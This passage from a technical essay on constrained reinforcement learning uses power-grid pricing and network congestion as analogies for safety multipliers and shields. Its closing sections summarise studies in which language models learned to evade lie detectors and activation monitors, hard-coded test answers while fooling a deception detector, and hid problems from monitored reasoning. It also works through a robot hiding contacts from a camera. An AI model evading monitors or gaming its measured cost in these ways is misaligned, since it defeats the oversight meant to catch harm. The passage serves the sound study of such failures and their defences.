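A designer who looked only at performance with the filter would choose α = 1, but the drone trained with that setting could hardly fly the course without the filter. Raising α to 10 reduced the return by less than 2% and removed most of the drone's dependence on the filter. Every drone still broke constraints when it flew unfiltered.

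In the other experiment, from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a two-player version of Snake. When they played without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, while an agent trained with one won 698. Penalising each blocked action during training raised the second figure to 776. The paper suggests that the penalty comes too long before the collision it stands for, which makes the rule harder to learn. With the shield on during play, each agent won between 906 and 925 games.

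Fading out the shield during training gives the agent some experience of acting alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a test in which the probability of using the shield fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agent then had far fewer violations than one that never had a shield, but it still had some.

The alternative is to keep the filter permanently. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a filter with no safety term in its reward, so safety and return don't compete in the policy's objective. The policy's dependence on the filter does no harm while the filter works. But the arrangement is unsafe by the N-1 standard, because losing one element, the filter, removes all the protection.

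### Logging blocked actions

To keep the multiplier working, the designer needs to count blocked contacts as well as real ones. Let c be the real contacts in an episode and b the estimated number that the shield prevented. The agent trains on reward minus λ × (c + b), and the multiplier becomes

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average of c + b − d))

where η is the step size again. The example agent then stays at λ = 1 and attempts 25 contacts, which the shield blocks. The count has to appear in both places. If b affects only the reward, the multiplier still falls to zero. If b affects only the update, the multiplier can rise without end, because the agent pays nothing for its blocked attempts.

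Overrides can outnumber the contacts they prevent, because a cautious shield blocks some harmless actions and may override a robot 50 times while the robot pushes towards a single hazard. The log should record the proposed action, the executed action, the size of the correction and, if the shield can estimate it, the probability that the proposed action would have caused a contact. Summing these probabilities gives a better value of b than counting overrides. In a simulator, the designer can check the estimate by running the saved policy for a few hundred episodes with the shield off.

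The charge also has to apply to the action the policy proposed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that on-policy algorithms such as PPO must learn from that action, paired with the result of the action the filter executed. Off-policy algorithms can store the executed action instead, but the charge for a blocked contact would then apply to the safe replacement. Storing the proposed action separately, along with its charge, would avoid this.

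Any report should plot real contacts separately from those the shield blocked. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter for a drifting car made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later, a sign that the policy itself was becoming safer. If blocked contacts rise while real contacts stay at zero, the agent is relying more on the shield.

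A designer could also give blocked contacts their own limit and multiplier. Dual ascent would then find the penalty, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found by trying four values of α.

### Verdicts

| Remedy | Verdict for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual queue as the multiplier | Tested in agents | It is dual ascent with a step size of 1/V |
| Internal limit that adapts to hold a margin | Supported only by argument | The evidence comes from simulated network links |
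| Limit tightened to reach zero violation | Supported only by argument | The Triple-Q proof needs impossibly long runs and lets episodes offset each other |
| N-1 test with each sensor or motor disabled | Supported only by argument | It adds constraints for which the duality gap may not be zero |
| Reserves, in the form of a fallback policy | Tested in agents | It prevented all violations on a simulated car that could always stop safely |
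| Load shedding | Not transferable | It cuts off some users to protect the rest, and a single agent has no others to protect |
| Action projection and shields | Tested in agents | They greatly reduced violations but need safety rules, a model or a safe set |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Tested in agents | It held the limit no better than plain dual ascent on four navigation tasks |
| Fading out the shield | Tested in agents | It reduced violations but did not prevent them all |
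| Fixed penalty for blocked actions | Tested in agents | It reduced dependence on the shield, by an amount that varied with the penalty |
| Blocked contacts counted in the multiplier | Supported only by argument | The experiments used fixed penalties |

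## Capping the price when a limit cannot be met

A shield that hides contacts can drive the multiplier to zero. The opposite problem occurs when no policy can meet the limit, because dual ascent then keeps raising the multiplier until training ends.

Suppose a robot's training course is so crowded that even the most careful policy makes 30 contacts per episode, against a limit of 25. With a step size of 0.005, the multiplier rises by 0.025 per update, or 25 over 1,000 updates. Then someone clears part of the course, and the same policy makes only 15 contacts. The multiplier now falls by 0.05 per update, so it takes 500 updates to lose the 25 it gained. During that time the agent is more cautious than the limit requires. It could make ten more contacts per episode and stay within the limit, which would add about 11 units of reward if its reward responds like the example agent's.

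Control engineers call this integrator windup. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes the general case, in which a controller reaches a physical bound and the process stops responding to feedback. Here the bound is the most careful policy the robot can learn. Raising the price further doesn't change what the robot does, but the running total keeps growing.

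### Price caps in Texas

Grid operators face the same problem when a line is overloaded and no available plant can relieve it. Suppose the town that needs 150 MW has a local plant that can produce only 30 MW. The line rated at 100 MW must then carry 120 MW, whatever the price. The operator's software therefore uses a penalty factor, which caps the shadow price of the line's limit. With a factor of $2,000, the price in the town is $2,020 (the distant plant's $20 plus the penalty), and the line stays 20 MW over its limit.

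ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) sets the Texas caps. The cap is $5,251 per megawatt for an overload that exists with all equipment working. For an overload that would follow the loss of one element, the cap is $4,500 on lines above 200 kilovolts, $3,500 between 100 and 200, and $2,800 below 100. Once the shadow price reaches its cap, the software lets the flow exceed the limit without raising the price further. Operators then intervene, for example by switching lines, starting more plants or preparing to shed load.

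The caps also determine which plants the software will use. If moving a megawatt of output from one plant to another relieves the line by only 0.02 MW, a cap of $4,500 justifies a price difference of at most $90 between them. Using a $2,000 offer at that effectiveness would require a cap of $100,000. But a cap that high could add $50,000 per megawatt-hour to the price at a location with a large effect on the line, so ERCOT accepts that some overloads will remain.

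Some limits cannot be met for weeks. ERCOT classes a constraint as irresolvable if its software fails to clear the overload for more than two consecutive hours on more than four consecutive days, or for more than 20 hours in any 30 days. It then takes the least effective plant that can still help, ignoring those with a shift factor below 0.02, and divides that plant's highest permitted offer by its shift factor. The result becomes the new cap, since a higher price would bring in no more useful plants. The cap can't fall below $2,000 or rise above the ordinary cap. For a plant with an offer of $60 and a shift factor of 0.02, the new cap is $3,000.

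ERCOT also keeps a running total of what the best-placed plant could have earned above its approximate operating cost. If the total passes $95,000 per megawatt in a calendar year, the cap drops to $2,000 or less, and ERCOT must review line outages and plan repairs by set deadlines.

#### A price that rises in steps

Until December 2025, ERCOT used a stepped curve for a different limit, the requirement that generation match demand. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024) lists the steps:

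| Shortage of generation | Penalty per MWh |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 MW | $250 |
| 5 to 10 MW | $300 |
| 10 to 20 MW | $400 |
| 20 to 30 MW | $500 |
| 30 to 40 MW | $1,000 |
| 40 to 50 MW | $2,250 |
| 50 to 100 MW | $4,500 |
| Above 100 MW | Highest permitted offer plus $1 |

The steps in the penalty curve let prices climb gradually during a shortage instead of jumping to the maximum. They also determined which limit the software would violate first when it could not meet both. Suppose the only spare plant offers power at $50, and half its output would flow over an overloaded line whose shadow price is already at its $4,500 cap. Each extra megawatt would cost $50 plus half of $4,500, or $2,300. The software therefore allowed a shortage of up to 50 MW, at a penalty of no more than $2,250 per megawatt, before it overloaded the line further. ERCOT replaced the curve with a single penalty when it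 began choosing energy and reserves in the same calculation.

#### When caps add up

Capping each constraint's shadow price does not cap the total price, because the software checks a line against many possible failures and each check that shows an overload has its own shadow price. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025) include a case from 19 February 2025 in which the energy price was $495 but the price at one battery's location reached about $24,481.

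The Lower Colorado River Authority, a Texas utility, proposed that ERCOT price only the worst overload when several failures overload the same line and the plants' shift factors are nearly identical in each case. In May 2026 ERCOT proposed a looser test that only requires each plant to affect the overloads in the same direction. According to ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026), a subcommittee of market participants voted unanimously in June 2026 to recommend this amended version. One participant had objected to dropping constraints that the software can resolve.

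### PJM's two penalty factors

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, uses one penalty factor to direct plants and another to set prices in its day-ahead market. PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* gives defaults of $30,000 for directing plants and $2,000 for setting prices. The high factor makes the software try almost everything else before it lets a line exceed its limit, while the separate pricing factor keeps the $30,000 charge from being passed on to buyers. In the real-time market, the default is $2,000 for most constraints.

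A very high factor can make the calculation harder. In a notice of 27 January, PJM (2026) cut the day-ahead dispatch factor to $2,000 for six constraints because valid solutions were hard to reach. It had made similar exceptions since November 2022.

Penalty factors are also expensive when a limit is stricter than necessary. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, calculated that they added $14.75 per megawatt-hour to the average price in the first half of 2026, up from $5.32 a year earlier. This rise was the largest part of the overall price increase. PJM sometimes lowers a line's limit in its software, and Monitoring Analytics considers the resulting penalty factors misapplied about 94% of the time. An agent trained to an internal limit of 22 could have the same problem if its real limit of 25 is achievable but 22 is not.

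### Northern Neck, 2022

Three transmission lines serve the Northern Neck, a peninsula in eastern Virginia. On 5 January 2022, PJM took one out of service for a rebuild that it expected to last almost two years. Only one set of small gas turbines could relieve the other two lines. On cold mornings the turbines ran at full output and the lines were still overloaded, so the congestion price jumped from a typical $300 to the $2,000 penalty factor. By midday, local solar panels had removed the congestion and the price was near zero. The penalty factor set the price in 334 five-minute intervals over two weeks, about 8% of the total.

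PJM's *Proposed Amendment to the Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor* (2022) argued that nobody could respond to this price. The peninsula had 0.1 MW of registered demand response (customers who are paid to use less power) and needed more than 1,000 times as much. A new power plant would take years to build, and the rebuilt line would then remove the congestion that was supposed to pay for the plant.

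PJM proposed raising the line limit in its pricing software high enough that the turbines' offers would set the price. Operators would still protect the real lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power prices, agreed in February 2022 and suspended the penalty factor there until the rebuild was complete.

Citadel, an energy trading firm, challenged the decision. Traders like Citadel can buy rights that pay out when a path is congested. In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld FERC's decision by two votes to one. Judge Millett (2023) wrote for the majority in *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* that FERC could reasonably reject a price that was "all pain and no gain".

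Judge Walker dissented, saying that FERC had changed its standard without explanation. FERC had first justified the suspension by saying that the penalty factor would not lead to investment that helped relieve the congestion. The local utility had brought forward an upgrade to another of the three lines, and Citadel said the factor had accelerated it. When FERC reconsidered the case, it said the upgrade might not resolve the congestion completely. Walker would have sent the case back, without deciding whether the factor should return.

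When FERC refused to reverse itself, Danly (2022), in *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, pointed out that there had been no congestion since 15 March and wanted the factor restored. PJM attributed the lack of congestion partly to mild weather and expected congestion to return when demand rose.

The majority replied to Walker that Citadel had not properly raised its argument with FERC, so the court never decided whether the price had hastened the upgrade. PJM suggested that the work was routine and already planned. The case is a good reason to check whether anything can respond to a price before leaving it at its cap. Walker's objection matters too, because it is easy to miss a partial response by checking only whether the violation has disappeared.

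### Texas, February 2021

During the winter storm of February 2021, Texas regulators issued orders on the 15th and 16th that put the wholesale price at its $9,000 cap, where it stayed for days. ERCOT, the grid operator, chose how long to keep it there, and the price remained high after the power cuts had ended. This resembles windup, but no integrator was involved. London Economics International, a consultancy, found that ERCOT intentionally changed its price-setting process to carry out the orders.

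ERCOT withdrew its last instruction to cut off customers at 23:55 on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics (2021), which monitors the Texas market, concluded that the order required ERCOT to stop holding the price there as soon as the cuts ended. It estimated that the delay overpriced energy by $16 billion.

A correction would not have saved consumers that much, because many suppliers owned power plants or had bought power in advance. After offsetting each company's purchases against its sales, Potomac Economics put the effect of its recommended corrections at $5.1 billion. About $4.2 billion of this came from the extended $9,000 price, and the rest from reserves that ERCOT had priced above $9,000.

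The governor, the lieutenant governor and 28 of the state's 31 senators called for a reversal, according to S&P Global, but the regulators declined to change the prices. Potomac Economics acknowledged that correcting them had become more complicated because futures contracts had already settled at the original prices.

The power company Luminant challenged the orders in court. The Texas Supreme Court upheld them in June 2024 in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC*, with an opinion by Chief Justice Hecht. The law firm Reed Smith reads the ruling as allowing regulators to recalculate the prices but not requiring them to.

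A multiplier that grew while its limit was violated eventually falls as slack accumulates, but a price held by hand needs a written condition for its release. So does a multiplier that a designer freezes at a high value during an emergency.

### Capping the multiplier

The simplest protection in training is an upper bound:

new λ = min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η × (C − d)))

Suppose the multiplier in the crowded course starts at 1 and has a cap of 3. It reaches the cap after 80 updates and stays there. When the course is cleared, it returns to 1 in 40 updates instead of the 500 it would need without the cap.

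*Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) uses this rule for agents that decide where to process vehicles' computing tasks. The multiplier rises when too few tasks succeed. The paper's bound on the average violation includes an extra term that depends on how well the policy has been trained.

A cap on the multiplier lets the agent break the limit for a known penalty. With a cap of 3, the agent will make a contact whenever avoiding it would lose more than 3 units of reward. The agent may therefore exceed the limit even when the limit is achievable. If the agent's contacts followed 65 − 10λ, meeting a limit of 25 would take a multiplier of 4. At the cap of 3, the agent would make 35 contacts indefinitely. Spoor and colleagues found that the best fixed multiplier for their goal task with a limit of 10 was 4.67, so a cap of 3 would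 have been too low there as well.

A designer who has one policy that meets the limit comfortably can calculate a cap that is high enough. Let r₀ be that policy's reward and δ the amount by which its cost is below the limit. At the correct multiplier λ*, the best value of the Lagrangian is at least r₀ + λ*δ. If the duality gap is zero, it also equals the best reward r* achievable within the limit. Therefore

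λ* ≤ (r* − r₀) / δ

The reward of an agent trained without any limit can replace r* in the formula, since it is at least as high. For the example agent, a policy with 5 contacts earns 45 units less than the unconstrained one and has a slack of 20. The correct multiplier is therefore at most 2.25 (it is actually 1), and any cap above 2.25 leaves the limit enforceable. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which covers several agents with shared limits, analyzes average violation under the assumption that some policy has slack on every limit. Without such a policy, the formula provides no cap.

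### Stopping the running total

In plain dual ascent the multiplier is the running total, so capping the multiplier also caps the total. A PID rule stores the total separately, so capping only the rule's output does not prevent windup. In the crowded course, the stored total would still climb to the equivalent of λ = 26. After the course was cleared, the price would stay at 3 for another 460 updates while the total came down.

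Anti-windup rules correct this. *BCPPO* (2026), a safe reinforcement learning method, leaves the total unchanged when the calculated multiplier is above its cap and the cost is over the limit, or when the calculated multiplier is below zero and the cost is under the limit. The paper proves that the total cannot grow while this rule applies, but does not claim that training converges.

A lower bound on the total matters just as much for safety. If the total could go negative, 1,000 updates at ten contacts below the limit would take it to −50 with a step size of 0.005. A later violation of five contacts would then continue for 2,000 updates before the agent faced any penalty. Dual ascent prevents this by flooring the total at zero. *SPPID* (2026), a general controller for constrained optimisation, feeds the floored multiplier back into the stored total, which makes the total decay to zero while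 the limit is slack. Extending the same feedback to an upper cap would pull the total back towards λ_max.

### Leaky totals and rescaling

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replaced the running total with a weighted average:

new I = I + w × (excess − I)

Old violations fade from this average. If the agent steadily exceeds its limit by five contacts, the average levels off at 5 however long the violation lasts. If w is 0.01 and the agent then drops to ten contacts below its limit, the average reaches zero after about 40 updates.

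The leak also has a drawback: like a proportional term without a running total, the average keeps the price positive only while the agent is over its limit. With λ equal to the average, the example agent would settle at about 26 contacts.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested their method on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25. It earned the highest return of the methods they compared and had fewer violations during training. But it also estimated costs differently and chose the safest of several sampled actions, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the leak itself.

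Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as the disturbance rejection method does, keeps the gradients manageable at λ = 26 but does not shorten the windup. A contact still counts as much as 26 units of reward, so the agent is just as overcautious while λ falls.

### Detecting a limit that no policy can meet

A multiplier at its cap may mean that the limit cannot be met, that the cap is too low, or that the policy is still learning. The most direct test is to train a copy of the agent only to reduce cost. If the copy's average cost stays at 30, a limit of 25 probably cannot be met, although a better algorithm might find a safer policy.

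A second test uses the Lagrangian and needs no extra training. Any policy within the limit has a score, reward − λ × (C − d), at least as high as its reward. If reward can never be negative, a negative best score therefore proves that no policy meets the limit. In the crowded course, an agent that earns 40 units of reward and makes 30 contacts has a negative score once λ passes 8. The test works only if training has found the best policy for that multiplier and the cap is high enough for the score to become negative.

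A simpler alarm, based on ERCOT's rule for irresolvable constraints, could stop training when the multiplier has been at its cap for most of a set number of updates and the cost has stopped falling. That number should be several times the delay and response time measured with the two-copy experiment, so that slow learning does not trigger the alarm. PJM suggested a similar general "circuit breaker" for penalty factors.

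If the limit cannot be met, the designer has to change the task, improve the robot or accept a looser limit. Raising the limit to 31, for example, would let the multiplier settle at a useful value, as PJM's change did for prices on the Northern Neck. Any report should still compare the agent's results with the original limit of 25.

### Choosing which limit gives way

Two limits can each be achievable alone but impossible to meet together. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training under several constraints, describes how the constraints' gradients can cancel each other and stall learning, or reinforce each other and make the multipliers oscillate. If the limits conflict permanently, both multipliers keep growing.

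When ERCOT's day-ahead market cannot meet every limit, it uses penalties to rank them. The penalties range from $300,000 for possible overloads on the smallest lines to $1,050,000 for existing overloads on the largest, and reach $5 million for a mismatch between generation and demand. The software therefore tends to relax the limits on small lines first.

Caps on multipliers would work similarly, but they would also set exchange rates between violations. Suppose the multiplier is capped at 10 for contacts with people and 2 for contacts with furniture, and both are at their caps. If avoiding one person means hitting three pieces of furniture, the agent hits the furniture, because the penalty is 6 instead of 10. If it means hitting six pieces, the furniture penalty rises to 12 and the agent hits the person. A designer who never wants that exchange needs either a much larger gap between the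 caps, which can make the penalties swamp the reward, or a shield that prevents contacts with people.

Penalties for overlapping constraints can add up, as ERCOT's caps did. If contact, impact force and damage each have a multiplier capped at 3, a collision that adds one unit of each can be penalized by up to 9. If the same actions reduce all three, the designer could activate only the constraint with the worst violation, following the Texas proposal.

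### Verdicts

| Remedy | Verdict for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the multiplier | Tested in agents | It limits windup, but a low bound can leave an achievable limit broken |
| Stepped penalty curve | Supported only by argument | The evidence comes from shortages in a power market |
| Separate factors for dispatch and prices | Not transferable | The multiplier has no separate bill to set |
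| High prices to attract new supply | Not transferable | No new participants can enter a training run |
| Freezing the total at the cap | Tested in agents | *BCPPO* uses it, with a proof that covers only the stored total |
| Leaky total | Tested in agents | It forgets old violations but leaves the agent slightly over its limit |
| Objective divided by 1 + λ | Tested in agents | It controls gradient size and does not shorten windup |
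| Alarm for an impossible limit | Supported only by argument | Slow learning can look the same |
| Relaxing the limit to an achievable level | Supported only by argument | It restores a useful price but gives up the original limit |
| Caps that rank several limits | Supported only by argument | They set exchange rates and cannot guarantee a strict order |
| Pricing only the worst of several overlapping violations | Supported only by argument | It is safe only if the same actions reduce all of them |

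## Protecting the measurement that sets the price

Every rule for updating the multiplier starts from a measured constraint cost. If the measurement misses some of the harm, the agent is not penalized for that part. Safety Gym's simulator counts contacts exactly, so the robot experiments there could not show this problem. A warehouse robot has to rely on a bumper switch, a camera or a neural network that evaluates video, and each has blind spots. Networks and power grids have long had to rely on measurements from participants who gain by distorting them.

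### Receivers that misreport

A TCP sender learns about congestion from the receiver's acknowledgements, which show which packets have arrived. *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that a dishonest receiver could make a standard sender transmit as fast as the receiver liked. The attacks exploited flaws in the TCP standard itself, so even a sender that implemented it correctly was vulnerable.

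One attack splits acknowledgements. At the start of a transfer, the sender raises its limit on packets in flight by one for each acknowledgement it receives. With one acknowledgement per packet, the number in flight doubles every round trip, from 1 to 2 to 4. If the receiver sends ten acknowledgements for each packet, the number grows from 1 to 11 to 121. Another attack acknowledges packets before they arrive, which hides losses and makes the round trip look shorter. According to a later IETF draft on detecting such receivers, Savage and colleagues' results show that even a fairly cautious version of this attack could halve the time to download a file over a real network.

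Suppose one receiver on the example link of capacity 10 passes on only half the congestion price, so its sender responds to λ/2. Total demand becomes 2/λ + 1/λ, and the price settles at 0.3 instead of 0.2. The misinformed sender's rate rises from 5 to 6.7 units per second, and the other sender's falls from 5 to 3.3. The link stays within its capacity because the router measures its own load, so the false report changes only how the senders share the link. In agent training, the same measurement usually sets both the agent's charge and the multiplier, so an error in it can let the agent exceed the limit.

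### Why sound fixes went unused

Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), the standard for marking packets instead of dropping them, relies on the receiver to report the marks. The receiver gets the data either way, so it can easily conceal them. *Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces* (Spring, Wetherall and Ely, 2003) describes a way to detect this concealment. The sender puts a random bit, the nonce, in each packet by choosing between two header codes that otherwise mean the same thing. A router marks a packet by overwriting the code, which erases the bit. The receiver has to return a running one-bit sum of the nonces, so to hide a mark it must guess the erased bit. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2 for one mark and 1 in 1,024 for ten in a row.

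The nonce worked as specified but was never widely used, so the IETF's *Change RFC 3540 to Historic* (2017) retired it. Black's *ECN Experimentation* (2018) recorded the end of the experiment, which freed the second header code for other uses. L4S, the low-latency service, now uses that code to identify its packets.

Re-ECN, a later proposal, made senders accountable to the network by having them declare in their packet headers how much congestion their earlier packets met. If 1% of packets are marked along the path but the sender declares only 0.5%, equipment near the receiver can detect the shortfall and drop packets. A sender that declares too much uses up its congestion allowance faster. According to an IETF draft setting out the case for re-ECN, the design is meant to make honest declarations the best choice even for a selfish sender or network.

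*Re-ECN* (Briscoe, 2014) explains that packet headers had too little space, so the design required the receiver to support ECN, and too few receivers did. The IETF's Congestion Exposure (ConEx) group therefore looked for other compromises. *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts, Abstract Mechanism, and Requirements* (Mathis and Briscoe, 2015) describes the resulting approach, in which senders again tell the network about recent congestion. ConEx did not come into general use either.

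The incentives to deploy the nonce were poor. It needed support at both ends, and a receiver that wanted to cheat could decline to support it. A sender that checked for cheating would mostly protect strangers who shared the link. There was also little visible abuse to make deployment urgent, since the IETF draft on dishonest receivers identified no TCP software that exploited the attacks. Spring and colleagues also wanted to give firewall developers time to accept the nonce's header patterns. A team training an agent faces fewer of these obstacles because it can change the agent, the sensors and the training loop together. It still has to put work into the extra measurement before it has seen any evidence of cheating.

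### Paying customers to use less

Demand response programs pay customers to use less power than they otherwise would. Meters can't measure what a customer would have used, so grid operators estimate it from past consumption and call the estimate a baseline. Customers earn more when their baseline is higher, so they gain from using extra power while the operator is setting it.

In July 2007, a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, joined such a programme in New England. The mill used about 95 MW and normally generated nearly all of it on site. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how the mill cut its generation by 30 to 40 MW during the five days that set its baseline, and bought replacement power for an extra $120,000. The mill then returned to normal generation and claimed the resulting drop in purchased power as a reduction.

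FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), which concerns the mill's consultant, explains why the baseline stayed high. The operator updated baselines daily but skipped days when it had accepted the customer's offer to reduce consumption. The mill offered at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour almost every weekday, and the operator nearly always accepted. The first day brought in $36,193, and at that rate the mill would recover the extra cost in four days. By February 2008, the programme had paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened.

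The mill agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million it had received, without admitting or denying fraud. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million to settle both amounts. The consultant argued that nobody could define a normal baseline for a mill whose purchases varied so much. FERC answered that the customer only had to operate as usual, and imposed a $7.5 million penalty on the consultant.

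The gas company Linde used a similar method on a larger scale at a plant in Indiana that could draw 330 MW. The Midcontinent operator, MISO, calculated the baseline from the previous 45 days and also left out days with accepted offers. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) says Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. If prices stayed constant, each extra megawatt-hour used during the seven days could earn payment for about 5.4 megawatt-hours of supposed reductions. From 2020, Linde ran some equipment only to raise its consumption and vented the resulting gases.

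Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, while the local utility returned $7.7 million. Neither company admitted or denied the violations. The meters in both cases were accurate, but the operators compared their readings with a distorted reference, so tamper-proof meters would not have helped.

#### How the rules changed

New England's operator responded in February 2008 by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121. The mill's consultant told its managers that offers would then fail on many days, which would let the baseline adjust to actual consumption.

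MISO's changes came later and went further. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025) says that payments in the affected part of MISO's programme fell to $3.2 million in 2023, after the participants under investigation had left. It also describes a second scheme, in which a factory already closed for maintenance could sell the resulting drop in its electricity use as a reduction. In early 2025, MISO filed rules meant to ensure that it paid only for real reductions.

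MISO also tightened its tests of whether customers could cut consumption as promised. It had accepted "mock tests", in which customers submitted data without reducing their use. Under rules described in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025), most customers must demonstrate their full registered reduction. Customers that promise to drop to a fixed level must normally start the test at 80% or more of their maximum hourly demand, so they cannot pass by testing when they are already using little power.

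Testing alone does not ensure that resources perform in an emergency. On 23 June 2025, MISO called on 565 MW of emergency resources in the Midwest. Patton (2025), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, found that only 45% of that capacity performed, and recommended penalties. FERC approved tougher penalties in October 2026. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*, reports that two commissioners wanted participants to watch whether the rules also drove out customers that performed well.

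### What a gap does to the multiplier

Random errors in measuring an agent's cost are fairly easy to correct. If a camera misses one contact in five whatever the agent does, 25 measured contacts mean about 31 real ones, so holding the real number at 25 requires a measured limit of 20. Errors that depend on the agent's behaviour are worse, because training can shift contacts into the camera's blind spots.

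Suppose the example agent can reduce its measured cost in two ways. It can avoid contacts, as before, or take routes that keep them out of the camera's view. The first few contacts are easy to hide and later ones require longer detours, so at a multiplier of λ the agent avoids 40λ contacts and hides 10λ. Its measured cost is then 65 − 50λ, which meets the limit of 25 at λ = 0.8:

| | Camera sees everything | Some contacts can be hidden |
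|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.8 |
| Measured contacts | 25 | 25 |
| Real contacts | 25 | 33 |
| Reward lost | 20 | 16 |

The run with hidden contacts looks better on the usual curves because it meets the limit with a lower multiplier and more reward. A higher multiplier also leads the agent to hide more contacts. Tightening the limit on measured contacts to 15 raises λ to 1, and the agent hides ten contacts instead of eight. The actual number of contacts still falls to 25, because the agent also avoids more of them.

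Now suppose each hidden contact loses the agent 0.5 units of reward, however many it hides. Below λ = 0.5 it hides nothing. Above 0.5 it still avoids only 20 contacts, because avoiding each further one would lose it more than 0.5 units, and it hides the remaining 45. The measured cost drops from 45 to zero, but the true number of contacts stays at 45 no matter how far λ rises. On a plot of measured cost against λ, this drop looks like the jump between a risky policy and a careful one, so a designer who finds such a jump should also check the sensor.

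The agent does not need to intend any of this, because training also rewards behaviour that falls in a blind spot by chance.

### Learned detectors under pressure

The clearest recent experiments use language models, with neural networks as detectors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector to help label which answers were better, with 65,000 examples that paired truthful and deceptive answers. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from answers it writes during training, could learn to evade the detector, and deception rates exceeded 85%. GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if training penalised the model strongly enough for drifting from its original behaviour. Training only on fixed pairs of answers kept deception below 25%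 at realistic detection rates. Lagrangian training is closer to GRPO, because the agent keeps trying new behaviour and can come across the detector's mistakes.

In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to evade detectors that read their internal activity, while keeping their outward behaviour the same. Detectors that judged each token (a word or part of a word) separately were highly vulnerable, while those that combined evidence across the text resisted evasion. Models that had learned to evade one vulnerable detector could also evade others of the same type that were not used in training. Because the models were explicitly trained to evade, the experiment shows what they can learn under direct pressure, but is weaker evidence of how often evasion happens by accident.

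*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) used a more natural setting, programming tasks in which a model can cheat by hard-coding the test answers. Some models trained with a penalty from a deception detector kept cheating but added justifications that the detector accepted. Others became honest when trained with both a large penalty and a strong pull towards the original model. A larger penalty therefore does not always lead to more evasion. In the warehouse example, the pull would work by penalizing detours around the camera, so that avoiding contacts became the easier way to reduce the charge.

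Penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning carries a similar risk, because the model may keep the problem out of its reasoning without changing its behaviour.

### Which protections carry over

#### Signals the agent cannot change

The agent should not be able to edit its cost record. For instance, a separate computer can store the bumper's readings, and the training loop can treat missing data as a fault instead of as zero contacts, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by disconnecting its sensor. Write protection stops false entries, but the agent can still act where the sensor can't detect contact, just as a mill can raise its baseline even when its meter is accurate.

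#### Random audits

An audit measures some episodes more thoroughly, for example by having people review video from several angles. The IETF draft on dishonest receivers describes a version of this for networks, in which the sender creates a gap in the data and checks whether the receiver reports it. In power grids, a 2021 audit by Potomac Economics found that the projects of a company selling energy efficiency as capacity did not reduce MISO's peak demand, and MISO disqualified the company. FERC later sought a penalty of nearly $1 billion, mostly for the company's sales in neighbouring PJM over several years.

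For the agent that hides eight contacts per episode, audits would give a corrected count of 25 + 8 = 33. The designer could lower the limit on measured contacts by eight, to 17. The agent would then make 26.6 contacts and hide 9.6 of them. Repeating the correction brings the real number to 25. The correction fails for the agent that can hide any number of contacts at 0.5 each, because a tighter limit does not change how many contacts it makes.

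Penalizing hidden contacts works in both cases. If the designer audits 10% of episodes at random and applies a penalty of 10λ for each hidden contact found, the average penalty for a hidden contact is λ, the same as for a visible one. Hiding a contact also loses the agent some reward, so it has no reason to hide one. The multiplier's update must also count each hidden contact found as ten, or λ will still be too low.

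The agent must not be able to tell which episodes the designer will audit. The Rumford mill knew which five days would count. The designer can keep the agent from knowing in advance by recording every episode in full and choosing which to audit after they have finished. Audits are also noisy. If hidden contacts per episode have a standard deviation of 10, the designer needs 100 audits for a standard error of 1. At 13 episodes per batch and an audit rate of 10%, collecting those audits takes about 77 batches, so their average responds far too slowly to control the multiplier from batch to batch.

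#### A cost measure kept out of training

Once audit results affect the agent's reward, training can exploit the auditors' mistakes too. The designer therefore needs another measure that never enters training. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this design for reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised language models against the imitations, the imitations' scores kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it approximately followed

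true score = d × (α − β × log d)

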